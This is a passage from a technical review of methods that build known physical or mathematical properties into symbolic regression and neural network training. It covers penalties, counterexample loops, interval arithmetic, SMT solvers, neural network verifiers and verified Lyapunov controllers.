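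In the 2020 paper, the minimum number of points for LGGA includes the initial points as well as the generated ones. The eight points for parallel resistance could then come from as few as two measurements, as in our table of eight, and the saving in laboratory work would be larger than the drop from 21 to 8 suggests. It would also mean that a point from LGGA helps Eureqa more than a random point, even when both have correct labels. The likely reason is where the points lie, since points on the edges of the domain quickly rule out sums and other linear formulas. Ashok and colleagues suggest that such boundary points sharply reduce the number of viable formulas. A user could add these points by hand without running a genetic algorithm.

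TuringBot's result for parallel resistance contradicts this way of counting, because a total of one point cannot include both an initial point and a generated one. The result is also surprising, because if the only point is R(2, 3) = 1.2, the constant 1.2 fits perfectly and is much simpler than the true law. TuringBot could have returned the law only if its settings or the test procedure favored the law over the constant.

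The 2020 paper has other discrepancies. It lists 16 equations with their known properties, but its results table has 17 rows. The extra row is gqB/2m, so a reader cannot tell which properties produced its points. The abstract reports that data efficiency improved by "up to 61.9%", which matches parallel resistance, where the saving is 13 points out of 21. But two entries in the published table reach 62.5%, one of them for gqB/2m. The abstract also reports that the programs solved up to 30% more equations. If Eureqa solved 13 of the 16 equations alone and all 16 with LGGA, the increase is 23%. Among the 12 equations in the abstract, it is 33%. These discrepancies don't undermine the large differences for Eureqa, but the summary percentages are less reliable than the individual rows.

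The third experiment used AI Feynman 2.0, a program that automatically searches the data for symmetries and other simplifying structure. It did not finish on any of the equations, so there was no accuracy to compare. Its developers designed it with equations from Feynman's physics lectures in mind, so a problem with the time limit or the set-up is a plausible explanation.

A clearer test would compare runs of the same search with only the penalty, with only the new points, with both, with neither, and with all the points generated in advance. The released code takes the penalty and the point generator as separate functions, so most of these runs should be easy to set up.

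### Later evidence on each half

There appears to be no independent replication of LGGA from 2021 to 2026, and no published ablation that separates its two uses of known properties. Later papers, including *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025), cite it, but its closest successors mostly develop the penalty and leave out the generated labels.

In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023) leave the data set unchanged, which they name as an important difference from LGGA. Their results therefore show what a penalty can do alone. They studied adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface, using four historical data sets. The known properties were that the amount of adsorbed gas is zero at zero pressure, that it rises from there with a finite slope, and that it never falls as pressure increases.

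The experiments used two programs. PySR multiplied a formula's loss by a fixed penalty for each property the formula broke. The Bayesian Machine Scientist, which samples formulas according to their probability, assigned a lower prior probability to formulas that broke a property. The table shows the percentage of all generated formulas that satisfied the zero condition.

| Data | PySR, no penalty | PySR, penalty | Bayesian, no penalty | Bayesian, penalty |
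|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen on mica | 2.2% | 10% | 37% | 72% |
| Methane on mica | 4.1% | 5.7% | 33% | 59% |
| Isobutane in silicalite | 3.4% | 5.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Nitrogen on a catalyst | 6.2% | 4.7% | 16% | 85% |

The penalty worked much better in the Bayesian program than in PySR, where at least 90% of the formulas still broke the zero condition. It did help PySR find the accepted law for nitrogen on mica, which PySR had missed without a penalty. For methane, though, the penalty was too small to displace a more accurate formula that broke the properties. Neither program found the catalyst's accepted law, which breaks the third property at some pressures.

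When data are scarce, a wrong formula can fit them exactly, and multiplying its error by a penalty then has no effect. For example, the candidate 0.8r1 − 0.4 has no error on the two resistor measurements, so its loss is zero however large the penalty is. LGGA adds its truth error to the data error, so it can penalize a formula that fits a small table perfectly.

Fox and colleagues also tried rejecting every formula that violated a property. This stalled both searches, because a search often has to go through formulas that violate a property to get from a good formula to a better one. Checking properties with computer algebra made the programs about ten times slower. LGGA's checks should be much faster, since they only evaluate each formula at a few points.

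The 2023 method of Kubalík and colleagues also keeps known properties in the loss, but tests them on generated inputs away from the measurements. It trains a neural network whose units are mathematical operations, so the result can be read as a formula. Parallel resistance is one of its four test problems. During training, the method adjusts the weights on the loss terms to keep the terms in chosen proportions. Kubalík and colleagues found this more effective than keeping the weights fixed, and it leaves fewer settings to tune for each problem. This may answer the question of how to set the weights, which LGGA left open.

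Some recent systems that use language models treat known properties as rules for accepting a formula. Xiao and colleagues' method gives these rules more influence as the search proceeds. In *AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent proposes formulas and another reviews them, and a better fit to the data cannot make up for breaking a mandatory requirement. AutoSR recovered all nine of the difficult equations it was tested on, including three that 12 earlier programs had missed. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested how much the stated requirements contributed.

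Evidence on the other half of LGGA, choosing new data where the candidate fails, comes from outside symbolic regression. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) used language models to learn regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. On the hardest simple patterns, the models succeeded 3.2% of the time with randomly chosen labelled strings and 23.8% with counterexamples. Adding a workflow of AI agents raised this to 38.1%. Counterexamples can therefore help much more than random examples, but here their labels came from knowledge of the correct pattern, whereas LGGA has only the labels that its known properties provide.

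*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) comes closer to directly comparing facts used in the loss with facts used in the data. Hara and Watanabe trained small networks on two tasks about graphs, which are objects connected by arrows: reversing every arrow, and making every connection run both ways. A checker examined each network up to three times during training. In some runs, the checker was given the target function and returned counterexamples with correct labels. In others, it was given only general properties, such as symmetry, and training penalized violations without using labels.

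| Feedback | Reversal, feedback off | Reversal, feedback on | Both ways, feedback off | Both ways, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled counterexamples | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Penalties for broken properties | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The numbers are counts of runs that ended with a correct program. Labelled counterexamples helped more, but the comparison is somewhat biased against the penalties. Training stopped as soon as the checker accepted a network, and the checker that tested only general properties easily accepted wrong ones, since even a constant output satisfied them all. With feedback on, it examined each network only 1.2 or 1.3 times on average, so most runs ended before a penalty could have any effect. When the penalties were in use, all 20 networks passed the check, but 12 were wrong.

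## How are violations found, and what does proving their absence cost?

LGGA's checks take little computation because they cover only the inputs in its table. Stronger checkers cover more of the input space, but they usually need more computation and work on fewer kinds of function. The strongest can prove that a property holds throughout the input space. The table below lists the main checkers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

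| Checker | What it proves when it finds no violation | Functions it handles | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data points | The property holds at those points | Any | In proportion to the number of points |
| Grid or random sample | The property holds at those points, and violations are probably rare elsewhere | Any | Exponentially with the number of inputs, for a grid |
| Gradient search | The property holds at the points it visited | Functions with useful slopes | With the number of starts and steps |
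| Interval arithmetic | The property holds throughout the region, if the computed bounds satisfy it | Most formulas, including those with sines and logarithms | Slowly with the length of the formula, but exponentially with the number of inputs if we split the region |
| SMT solver | The property holds throughout the region | Formulas built with +, −, × and ÷ | Up to doubly exponentially with the number of variables |
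| Neural network verifier | The property holds throughout the region | Mainly networks with simple, piecewise linear units | Up to exponentially with the number of units |

*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* calls checkers that test a finite set of points "optimistic", since they can accept a model that violates the property somewhere else. "Pessimistic" checkers accept a model only if their bounds prove the property, so they can reject a model that satisfies it.

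### Samples and gradient search

If a property holds at n new random points, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of the region. Sixty points give a limit of 5%, and the million random points used to check the final formulas in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* give a limit of 0.0003%. The points must be new because training may have removed violations only at the points it used. The limit is on how common violations are, not how large they are.

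A grid covers the region evenly, but it soon becomes coarse as inputs are added. In their 2022 comparison of methods, Błądek and Krawiec used 11 values per input for a two-input function and seven for a three-input function. For six inputs they used 1,024 points, or about three values per input.

Checking a grid of points can rule out violations above a chosen size if we also know how fast the violation can change. Suppose two resistances each range from 0 to 10 ohms, and the violation changes by at most 1 ohm per ohm of distance. To rule out every violation above 0.01 ohms, every pair of resistances must lie within 0.01 ohms of a grid point, which takes about 500,000 points. The same guarantee for six resistances would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ points.

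Sampling can still be good enough in practice without such a guarantee. Błądek and Krawiec checked their method's formulas with both grids of points and an SMT solver, and found few differences between the results. Kubalík and colleagues prefer sampling because it is fast and works with any function, but they acknowledge that a model can pass at every sampled point and still fail elsewhere. They suggest adding new points near those where the current models often fail, or drawing a batch of points and keeping the one where most models fail.

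A gradient search, such as projected gradient descent, can miss violations because its result depends on where it starts. For example, the earlier wrong formula r1 r2 (13 − r1 − r2)/36 breaks the rule that resistance is never negative for some inputs between 0 and 10 ohms. A search from (8, 8) reaches (10, 10), where the output is −19.4 ohms, but a search from (2, 2) moves toward (0, 0), where the output is 0, and finds no violation. The formula is negative on about a quarter of the input square, so ten random points would include a violation 94% of the time.

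Gradient search is less likely to miss a violation when it starts from several random points. It is most useful when there are many inputs and violations are rare, as with small changes to an image.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each input with the range of values it can take, and calculates with the ranges. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

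[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

For multiplication, the new range runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Functions such as exponential and sine have their own rules. The final range contains every value the formula can take, so if the range lies entirely above zero, the formula is positive throughout the region.

The range from interval arithmetic can be much too wide, though. Suppose we want to prove that the candidate f(a, b) = a + b is symmetric when both inputs are between 1 and 2. f(a, b) and f(b, a) both have the range [2, 4], and subtracting these ranges gives [2 − 4, 4 − 2] = [−2, 2]. But the difference is always 0, because everything in (a + b) − (b + a) cancels. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range because it treats the two sums as unrelated, as if one could be 4 while the other was 2, which is known as the dependency problem.

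Splitting the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds slowly. If we cut each input's range in half, the bounds in each box shrink to [−1, 1]. Shrinking them to [−0.01, 0.01] takes 200 pieces per input, or 40,000 boxes, and no number of boxes makes them exactly zero. Affine arithmetic, a refinement that tracks how each result depends on the inputs, gives exactly 0 here without splitting.

The way a formula is written also affects the computed range. If both resistances range from 1 to 10 ohms, the numerator of r1 r2/(r1 + r2) lies in [1, 100] and the denominator in [2, 20], so the computed range is [0.05, 50]. The equivalent formula 1/(1/r1 + 1/r2) gives the true range, [0.5, 5], because each input appears only once. Both ranges prove that the combined resistance is positive, but only the second proves that it never exceeds 10 ohms.

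The same problem affects monotonicity, which requires the formula's slope to have a fixed sign. The slope of the resistor law with respect to r1 is r2²/(r1 + r2)². Its computed range is [0.0025, 25], which proves that R rises with r1. But the usual rule for differentiating a quotient first gives

(r2(r1 + r2) − r1 r2)/(r1 + r2)²

The computed range of this expression is [−24.5, 49.75]. A program that does not simplify it cannot confirm that the true law is monotonic.

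### Shape-constrained symbolic regression

*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) introduced a method that uses these ranges to guide the search for a formula. The user supplies a range for each input and limits on the output or its slopes. For friction plates, for example, the friction coefficient should fall as pressure or temperature rises. The program works out each candidate formula's slopes and computes their ranges. If any range goes outside its limits, the candidate gets the worst possible score.

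A second version keeps the rejected formulas in a separate population and selects those with the smallest violations, so they can still lead to acceptable formulas. Neither version supports symmetry, which interval arithmetic handles badly.

The experiments covered 19 known formulas, each with and without noise, and four real data sets, for 42 problems in all. With constraints, the programs usually found formulas that had all the required properties, which they seldom did without constraints except on the easiest problems. But ordinary genetic programming had a lower test error without constraints on 27 of the 42 problems, and on 32 when it also fitted the coefficients of each formula. Constraints also increased run times about fivefold for genetic programming and doubled them for the version with two populations.

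The friction data show why a user might accept a higher error. Without constraints, many of the formulas gave extreme predictions outside the measured range, and some went to infinity at temperatures near zero. The formulas found with constraints gave more sensible predictions there, although a few fitted poorly and some were constant.

The paper does not establish why the errors were higher. Possible explanations include slower progress, less variety in the population and the rejection of correct formulas because their computed ranges were too wide. The resistor law shows that such rejections can happen even with two inputs.

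Polynomials allow a sharper proof than interval arithmetic. For inputs between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives r1² − 2r1 r2 + r2² a range of [−6, 6], but the expression equals (r1 − r2)², so it cannot be negative. A program can efficiently search for ways to write a polynomial as a sum of squares like this. Polynomials fitted with this method had the lowest test errors of the constrained models in the 2021 experiments. They were much longer than the evolved formulas, since a polynomial of degree eight in five inputs has 1,287 terms.

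Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, replaced rejection with penalties. The penalty is the distance by which a computed range exceeds its limits. Each constraint is scored separately, so there are no weights to choose. But wide ranges distort the penalties too. If the slope is not simplified, the true resistor law would have a penalty of 24.5, which breaks Abu-Mostafa's requirement that a perfect candidate have none.

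With the penalties, fewer than 2% of the final formulas broke a constraint when checked at 100,000 random points, compared with 42% to 94% for programs without constraints. The effect on accuracy depended on the noise level. The table counts the problems on which the best constrained method had a lower, equal or higher test error than the best unconstrained one. A noise level of 100% means the noise varied as much as the output.

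| Noise | Within the range of the data (13 problems) | Outside it (16 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 lower, 6 equal, 5 higher | 0 lower, 4 equal, 12 higher |
| 10% | 12 lower, 0 equal, 1 higher | 7 lower, 0 equal, 9 higher |
| 30% | 9 lower, 0 equal, 4 higher | 5 lower, 1 equal, 10 higher |
| 100% | 10 lower, 0 equal, 3 higher | 10 lower, 0 equal, 6 higher |

These counts favor the constrained methods because there were five of them and only three unconstrained ones. If all eight were equally good, a constrained method would come first on about eight of the 13 problems and ten of the 16. Only the result for 10% noise within the range of the data is clearly better than that. Outside the range, where prior knowledge should help most, the constrained methods never did better than this baseline.

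The averages don't show that the constraints greatly reduced error on some problems and greatly increased it on others. Haider and colleagues measured error as a percentage of the output's variance, so a model that always predicts the mean has an error of about 100%. On one problem with 30% noise, the constraints reduced genetic programming's error outside the range of the data from 377% to 9%. On another, without noise, they raised it from 28% to 266%. Haider and colleagues write in the abstract that constraints improve extrapolation, but in the conclusion they write that there is no convincing evidence of a general gain.

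Computing a range takes only slightly longer than evaluating the formula at one data point, and most of the extra work comes from deriving the slopes. Haider (2022) later tried a search algorithm designed for more than three scores at once in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III*. The median error fell slightly on all nine problems reported, but the differences were not statistically significant. Run times fell by 0.5% to 43%.

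### SMT solvers

An SMT solver works on the formula itself, so it can show that (a + b) − (b + a) is always zero. As in LGML, the program queries the solver for an input that breaks the property. For monotonicity, the query is for two values x < x′ with g(x) > g(x′), which adds one variable, so a query about a function of six inputs has seven variables.

A complete method exists for formulas built with the four arithmetic operations, so a solver with unlimited time could always reach the right answer. In the worst case, the method's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, but many queries about short formulas are easy.

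Sines and logarithms are harder. Kubalík and colleagues objected in 2020 that solvers did not fully support such functions, and that those that handled them were very slow on larger models. No solver, however fast, can decide every formula containing a sine. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so a solver that could decide every such formula could also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this.

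The usual workaround is to restrict the inputs to a bounded region and accept a small tolerance. Kubalík and colleagues warn that a solver using this approach can report false violations and miss real ones. Under the standard definition of the approach, however, only a reported violation is uncertain, and a report of no violations is still a proof.

### Counterexample-driven symbolic regression

Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, built an SMT solver into genetic programming to find formulas from very few measurements. Their test problems were gravity and two or three resistors in parallel, with 3, 5 or 10 noisy data points. A run succeeded if it found a formula that had a small enough error and provably had the required properties. Each run lasted up to half an hour.

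With ten measurements of two resistors and the looser of two error limits, the better version of the method succeeded in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on which properties the user supplied, while ordinary genetic programming succeeded in 0% to 8%. With three resistors, the better version succeeded in at most 20% of runs. The looser limit equals the average squared noise in the outputs, so even the true law's error could exceed this limit. This may explain some of the failures.

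A proof can mean little when the properties are weak. In the gravity problem, about half of the successful formulas always returned 0. These formulas are symmetric and never negative, and their error was small enough to pass in some runs. Requiring the force to rise strictly with each mass ruled them out.

In the 2022 version, Błądek and Krawiec used 300 training examples per problem. Each generation goes through the following steps:

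1. Test every formula on the training examples and the stored counterexamples.
2. Send a formula to the solver if it passes at least a chosen share of these tests. It passes a training example if its output is within 5% of the label.
3. If the solver finds an input at which the formula breaks a property, store that input without a label.
4. In later generations, use the solver to check whether each formula's output at that input is acceptable, and record 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

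The method needs no oracle because the stored counterexamples are incomplete tests. The search continues after a formula passes the solver's check, because the error on the data may still fall. It stops when the error on 75 separate validation examples has not improved for 25 generations, and returns the formula with the lowest validation error. That formula may still break a constraint, but the user can check this with the solver.

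The threshold in step 2 limits the number of slow solver calls. At 100%, a formula must fit all 300 training examples to within 5% before the solver checks it. At 75%, the solver checks many more formulas. The two settings led to similar shares of satisfied constraints, but the stricter one gave much lower test errors, so Błądek and Krawiec used it for their main comparisons.

They also had to combine errors in ohms with passes and failures. Suppose formula A misses a measurement by 30 ohms but is symmetric, while formula B misses it by 5 ohms and is not. If the program adds 1 to the squared error for a failed symmetry test, A scores 900 and B scores 26. The symmetry test has almost no influence here, but it would decide the ranking if the outputs were in kilohms.

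Lexicase selection applies the tests one at a time instead of adding their scores together. Each time the program needs a parent for the next generation, it puts the tests in random order and goes through them until one formula remains or the tests run out. For a property or a counterexample, it discards every formula that fails, unless they all fail. For a training example, it discards formulas whose errors are well above the median. It eliminates B if symmetry comes first, and probably eliminates A if the measurement comes first. Changing the units affects neither outcome.

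This removes the weight between different units, but the number of tests still matters. One variant of the method stores counterexamples and also tests every formula on each property as a whole. With 300 training examples and three properties, the chance that a property comes first is only 1%. Błądek and Krawiec therefore added a weight that makes the program draw properties more often. A weight of 5 raises the chance to about 5%, and the variant that satisfied the most constraints used this setting.

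That variant satisfied every constraint in 42% of runs on average, the highest rate in Błądek and Krawiec's comparison with standard regression methods. The solver could not check some of those methods' models, so they tested all the methods on random inputs. The 42% is therefore not the share of runs whose formulas were proven to satisfy the constraints. The standard methods either always or never satisfied all the constraints of a given problem.

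On average, though, the best standard methods satisfied a larger share of the individual constraints. They did better on symmetry and bounds, which made up 34 of the 46 constraints, while the counterexample method did better on monotonicity and on equalities such as f(0, 0) = 0. Some bounds are easy for a standard method. A random forest, for example, predicts averages of training outputs, so it cannot go beyond their range. The counterexample method did better on the rule that R is no larger than either resistance, which is harder because the limit changes with the inputs.

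Emphasizing the constraints increased the test error. The variant with the 42% success rate had significantly higher errors than the basic version with lexicase selection, which satisfied fewer constraints than the standard methods. Błądek and Krawiec suggest that the basic version's errors may be low because the constraints narrow the search. But ordinary genetic programming with lexicase selection, which ignores the constraints, had even lower errors, so the low errors probably come from using short formulas.

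On the data set of 209 processors, five standard methods satisfied all three constraints, while the variants of the counterexample method satisfied between 25% and 89% on average. Błądek and Krawiec then made the problem harder by replacing the cycle time with its inverse, the clock frequency. The squared errors ranged from 2,400 to 18,000 for the standard methods and from 3,100 to 5,400 for the counterexample variants. They see this as a sign that their method generalizes better, but the best standard method had the lowest error.

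The solver's share of the run time depended on how often the program called it. In the basic method, it was about 10% with a threshold of 100% and 30% with a threshold of 75%. When the program tested every formula on every property, the share was about 90% with ordinary selection but only 30% with lexicase selection, mainly because lexicase selection itself is slow. Błądek and Krawiec suggest replacing most of these proofs with approximate checks. A user could then run the solver only on the final formulas, where the proof matters most.

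### Verifiers for neural networks

A neural network has far too many operations for most SMT solvers, but specialized verifiers exploit its structure. They work best with ReLU units, which sum their weighted inputs to get z and output max(0, z). If z cannot change sign within the region, the unit is linear there and easy to bound. Otherwise, the verifier encloses the unit's output between two lines. For z between −4 and 4, these can be z/2 and z/2 + 2.

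Suppose two units both compute max(0, x), and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. For x between −4 and 4, each unit's output lies between 0 and 4, so interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−4, 4]. Bounding each unit with straight lines improves this to [−2, 2], since each output lies between x/2 and x/2 + 2. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is at least 0, both units output x, and if x is negative, both output 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, which proves that the network always outputs 0 on this range.

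This method is called branch and bound. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so six units give at most 64 cases and 100 units give up to about 10³⁰. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the verifier rarely has to split every unit, and its speed depends on which ones it splits first.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use failed proofs to make that choice. When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, their program finds the input where the lower bound is smallest and runs the real network on it. If the network breaks the property, the input is a counterexample. If not, the input is a false alarm, as in abstraction refinement, and shows where the bounds are too loose.

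In one of their examples, two units affect the output equally. z ranges from −2 to 18 in the first unit and from −4 to 4 in the second. Splitting the second unit removes more of the error, even though the first has the wider range, because at the false alarm the upper line is 2 above the second unit's true output and only 1 above the first's.

Li and colleagues added this rule to α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors, and compared it with a standard splitting rule. The task was to prove that small changes to an image could not change how the network classified it. The first three networks in the table classify small color photographs, and the last classifies handwritten digits.

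| Network | Mean time, standard rule | Mean time, new rule | Median time, new rule | Unfinished, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 7.0 s | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 3.0 s | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 3.6 s | 4% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 s | 9.6 s | 0.6 s | 1% |

The new rule was faster on average for two of the four networks. On the deep network, it cut the mean number of splits from 1,699 to 8. The large gaps between mean and median times for the other networks show that a few hard cases take up most of the computation.

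Each of these proofs covers only a small region around one image. A known property usually has to hold over the whole range of inputs, where more units can change sign and the bounds are looser. A verifier can split the input region instead of the units, which Li and colleagues note works well with few inputs but becomes impractical for images. Physical laws often have only a few inputs. For a small network that models two resistors, proving a bound on the output over the full range of both resistances should therefore be feasible.

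## How are zero conditions and sign rules enforced in neural networks?

One of the standard tools of control engineering consists of nothing but a zero condition and two sign rules. Engineers want to prove that a controlled system, such as a drone or a motorized pendulum balancing upright, returns to its target state after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V provides the proof. Its input x is the state of the system, such as its angles and speeds, and its output is a single number that behaves like energy. If we measure the state from the target, so that the target is x = 0, V must have three properties:

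- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V decreases as the system moves, at every state except 0.

Since any function with these properties will do, the loss can consist entirely of penalties.

### Why a Lyapunov function shows that a system settles

Take a system with one state variable that moves according to dx/dt = −x, and let V = x². V is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule,

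dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²

This is negative except at 0, so V has all three properties.

We can now show, without solving the equation, that the system settles. Suppose x starts at 2, where V = 4. As long as x is at least 0.1 from the target, V falls by at least 0.02 per second, so it must drop below 0.01 within 200 seconds. The same argument works for any smaller distance, and since V never rises, x cannot move away again. The 200-second limit is crude, since the exact solution, x = 2e^(−t), comes within 0.1 of the target after three seconds, but the argument also works for systems whose equations nobody can solve.

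Verifiers usually check the properties inside a box, but a system might leave the box while V is still falling. With V = x² + y² and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the system could move from (0.9, 0.9), where V is 1.62, to (1.2, 0), where V is 1.44. It cannot leave from a state where V is below 1, because V is at least 1 everywhere on the edge of the box and would have to rise. The guarantee therefore covers only the disc where V < 1. This disc is a proven part of the system's region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system settles.

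### Training on broken rules

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a network for V together with a controller, which reads the state and sets, for example, the torque of a motor. Their loss has one penalty for each rule:

L = average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt)] + V(0)²

The controller affects how the system moves, and therefore dV/dt, so training adjusts both V and the controller. The SMT solver dReal then searches the region for states where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. Training continues with any states it finds until the solver proves that none are left.

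Chang and colleagues tested the method on four systems with two to six state variables. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. Solver time was only 2% of training time for a pendulum and 8% for a balancing robot with two links. But training took 235 times as long for the robot as for the pendulum. They also had to relax the rules slightly for the robot and one other system to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

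If V is 0 everywhere, every penalty in the loss is zero, although V breaks both sign rules. The solver would reject this V, but retraining on the counterexamples could not correct it because their penalties would also be zero. Chang and colleagues use an optional term that rewards larger values of V to enlarge the region of attraction, and this term also discourages the constant 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead penalize some of their networks unless V exceeds a small multiple of the distance from the target, up to a cap. With a multiple of 0.1, this penalizes V = x² at distances below 0.1, even though x² is a valid Lyapunov function. This is acceptable here because training can choose another valid function, such as the absolute value of x, but it would be a serious flaw if we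 were fitting R.

Training also needs a reasonable starting controller. Suppose dx/dt = x + u, where the controller sets u = −kx. For k below 1, x moves away from 0, so no V can have all three properties. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training both networks from random starting values often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V for that controller, and only then train the two together. Chang and colleagues also start from a linear controller.

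*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) presents two ways to use the counterexamples. The first adds them to a growing training set, as Chang and colleagues do. The second uses gradient descent to directly reduce the worst violation at the state where the checker finds it.

*Fossil 2.0* (2023) describes a software tool that runs the same loop for many kinds of proof, with neural networks as candidates and SMT solvers as checkers. It can train a controller at the same time. Apart from Lyapunov functions, a common kind of proof is the barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Its sign rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh at every safe state, for some positive number α. At the edge of the safe region h is 0, so dh/dt cannot be negative there, and the system cannot cross into the unsafe states. Computer scientists use a similar function to prove that a program stops.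 Abate explains that this function has a minimum where the program ends and decreases at every step before that.

### Why checks fail near zero

For V = x² and dx/dt = −x, dV/dt is −0.02 at x = 0.1, −0.000002 at x = 0.001, and exactly 0 at the target, x = 0. Because the margin by which V satisfies the rule shrinks to zero at the target, a verifier can never prove that dV/dt is negative throughout a box that contains the target.

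Small errors in a network also cause violations near the target. Suppose training produces V = x² + 0.001x, which differs from x² by at most 0.001 for x between −1 and 1. This V is negative between −0.001 and 0. It also rises along the motion between −0.0005 and 0, because dV/dt = −2x² − 0.001x is positive there. A smooth Lyapunov function must have a slope of exactly zero at the target, but ordinary training only makes the slope approximately zero.

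Other violations near the target are false alarms. Chang and colleagues ran dReal with a tolerance of 0.01. At that tolerance, a solver checking V = x² could report a violation anywhere within 0.07 of the target. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that neural network verifiers have the same difficulty, since points arbitrarily close to the target can look like counterexamples. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that rounding can also give a tiny number the wrong sign.

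The usual remedy is to leave a small ball around the target out of the check. Chang and colleagues exclude balls with a squared radius of 0.01 to 0.04, and argue that disturbances this small are physically insignificant. But the check then no longer proves that the system settles at the target. For example, the system dx/dt = 0.01 − x settles at 0.01 instead of 0. With V = x², dV/dt is positive between 0 and 0.01, but the system still passes if the check excludes a ball of radius 0.1, because dV/dt is negative outside that ball.

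In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing in the method of Chang and colleagues makes the controller apply exactly the force that holds the system at its target, so the target may not be a resting point. They therefore call the method's guarantee of convergence unsound. Their own controller subtracts the network's output at the target and adds the correct force, so its output there is exactly the correct force for any network parameters.

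A system can also leave the excluded ball again. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the ball has a radius of 0.1. V reaches 1 at the top of the ball, (0, 0.1). The check could still pass if the system moved there, left the ball and drifted, with V just under 1, until x was almost 1, ten times the ball's radius. Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing the ball with the set of states where V is below a small threshold. Since V falls at the edge of that set, a system that enters it cannot leave. This proves that the system ends up near the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target. That is enough for a drone that only has to hover within a millimeter of a point.

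We can make the margin easier to check by comparing it with V itself. For V = x² and dx/dt = −x, the ratio of dV/dt to V is −2 at every distance from the target, so it doesn't shrink. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, builds on this idea to prove full convergence. Liu's candidate multiplies a known local Lyapunov function by a positive correction from a neural network. In our example it is

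V(x) = x² e^(G(x))

where G is a network minus its own output at 0. V is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere for any parameters. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −x² e^(G(x)) (2 + x G′(x))

where G′ is the slope of G. If the slope is never steeper than 10, the bracket is positive for every x within 0.2 of the target, so V decreases there. This short calculation covers the neighborhood of the target, and a solver has to check only the states further out. The method requires that, near the target, the system behaves like a simpler one with a known Lyapunov function. It also works for systems such as dx/dt = −x³, which slow down so much near the target that earlier methods of this type did not cover them.

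### Certified training

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier α-β-CROWN, training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting point, and the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it breaks no rule.

The two-stage method of 2025 is evidence of the first drawback. Its first stage produces a controller that mostly works, and its second trains on counterexamples. Li and colleagues tested each stage alone and then both together on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. With counterexamples alone, no run produced a controller that passed even a test on simulated motions. With the first stage alone, the controllers passed that test in every run, but none had a valid proof. With both stages, every run ended with a proof. Counterexamples were therefore necessary here,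 but they worked only on a candidate that was already nearly right.

The second drawback arises because training corrects only actual violations, while the verifier relies on bounds that can be looser than the network's true output. The earlier example network has two units that both compute max(0, x), and its output is their difference, which is always 0. If the rule is that the output must not exceed 0, there are no counterexamples, so training leaves the network unchanged. Yet for x between −4 and 4, the verifier's straight-line bounds only show that the output is at most 2, so the verifier must split the region. Halving the weight of both units in the output would lower that bound to 1 without changing the output, but training does not make this change because there are no counterexamples to prompt it.

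Certified training puts the verifier's own bounds into the loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, divide the region into boxes and treat each box as a training example. The main part of the loss is the average over the boxes of

max(0, U + ε)

where U is the verifier's upper bound on the violation in the box and ε is a small margin. Computing U takes the same kinds of operations as running a network, so gradient descent can lower it. The loss also includes the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each box, which helps to remove most counterexamples early on.

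A bound over a large box is too loose to be useful, so after each pass through the data, the program splits every box that still fails along the input that lowers the loss most. For a quadrotor drone limited to motion in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, the verifier could prove the rule in 95.6% of them, and splitting the rest further completed the proof.

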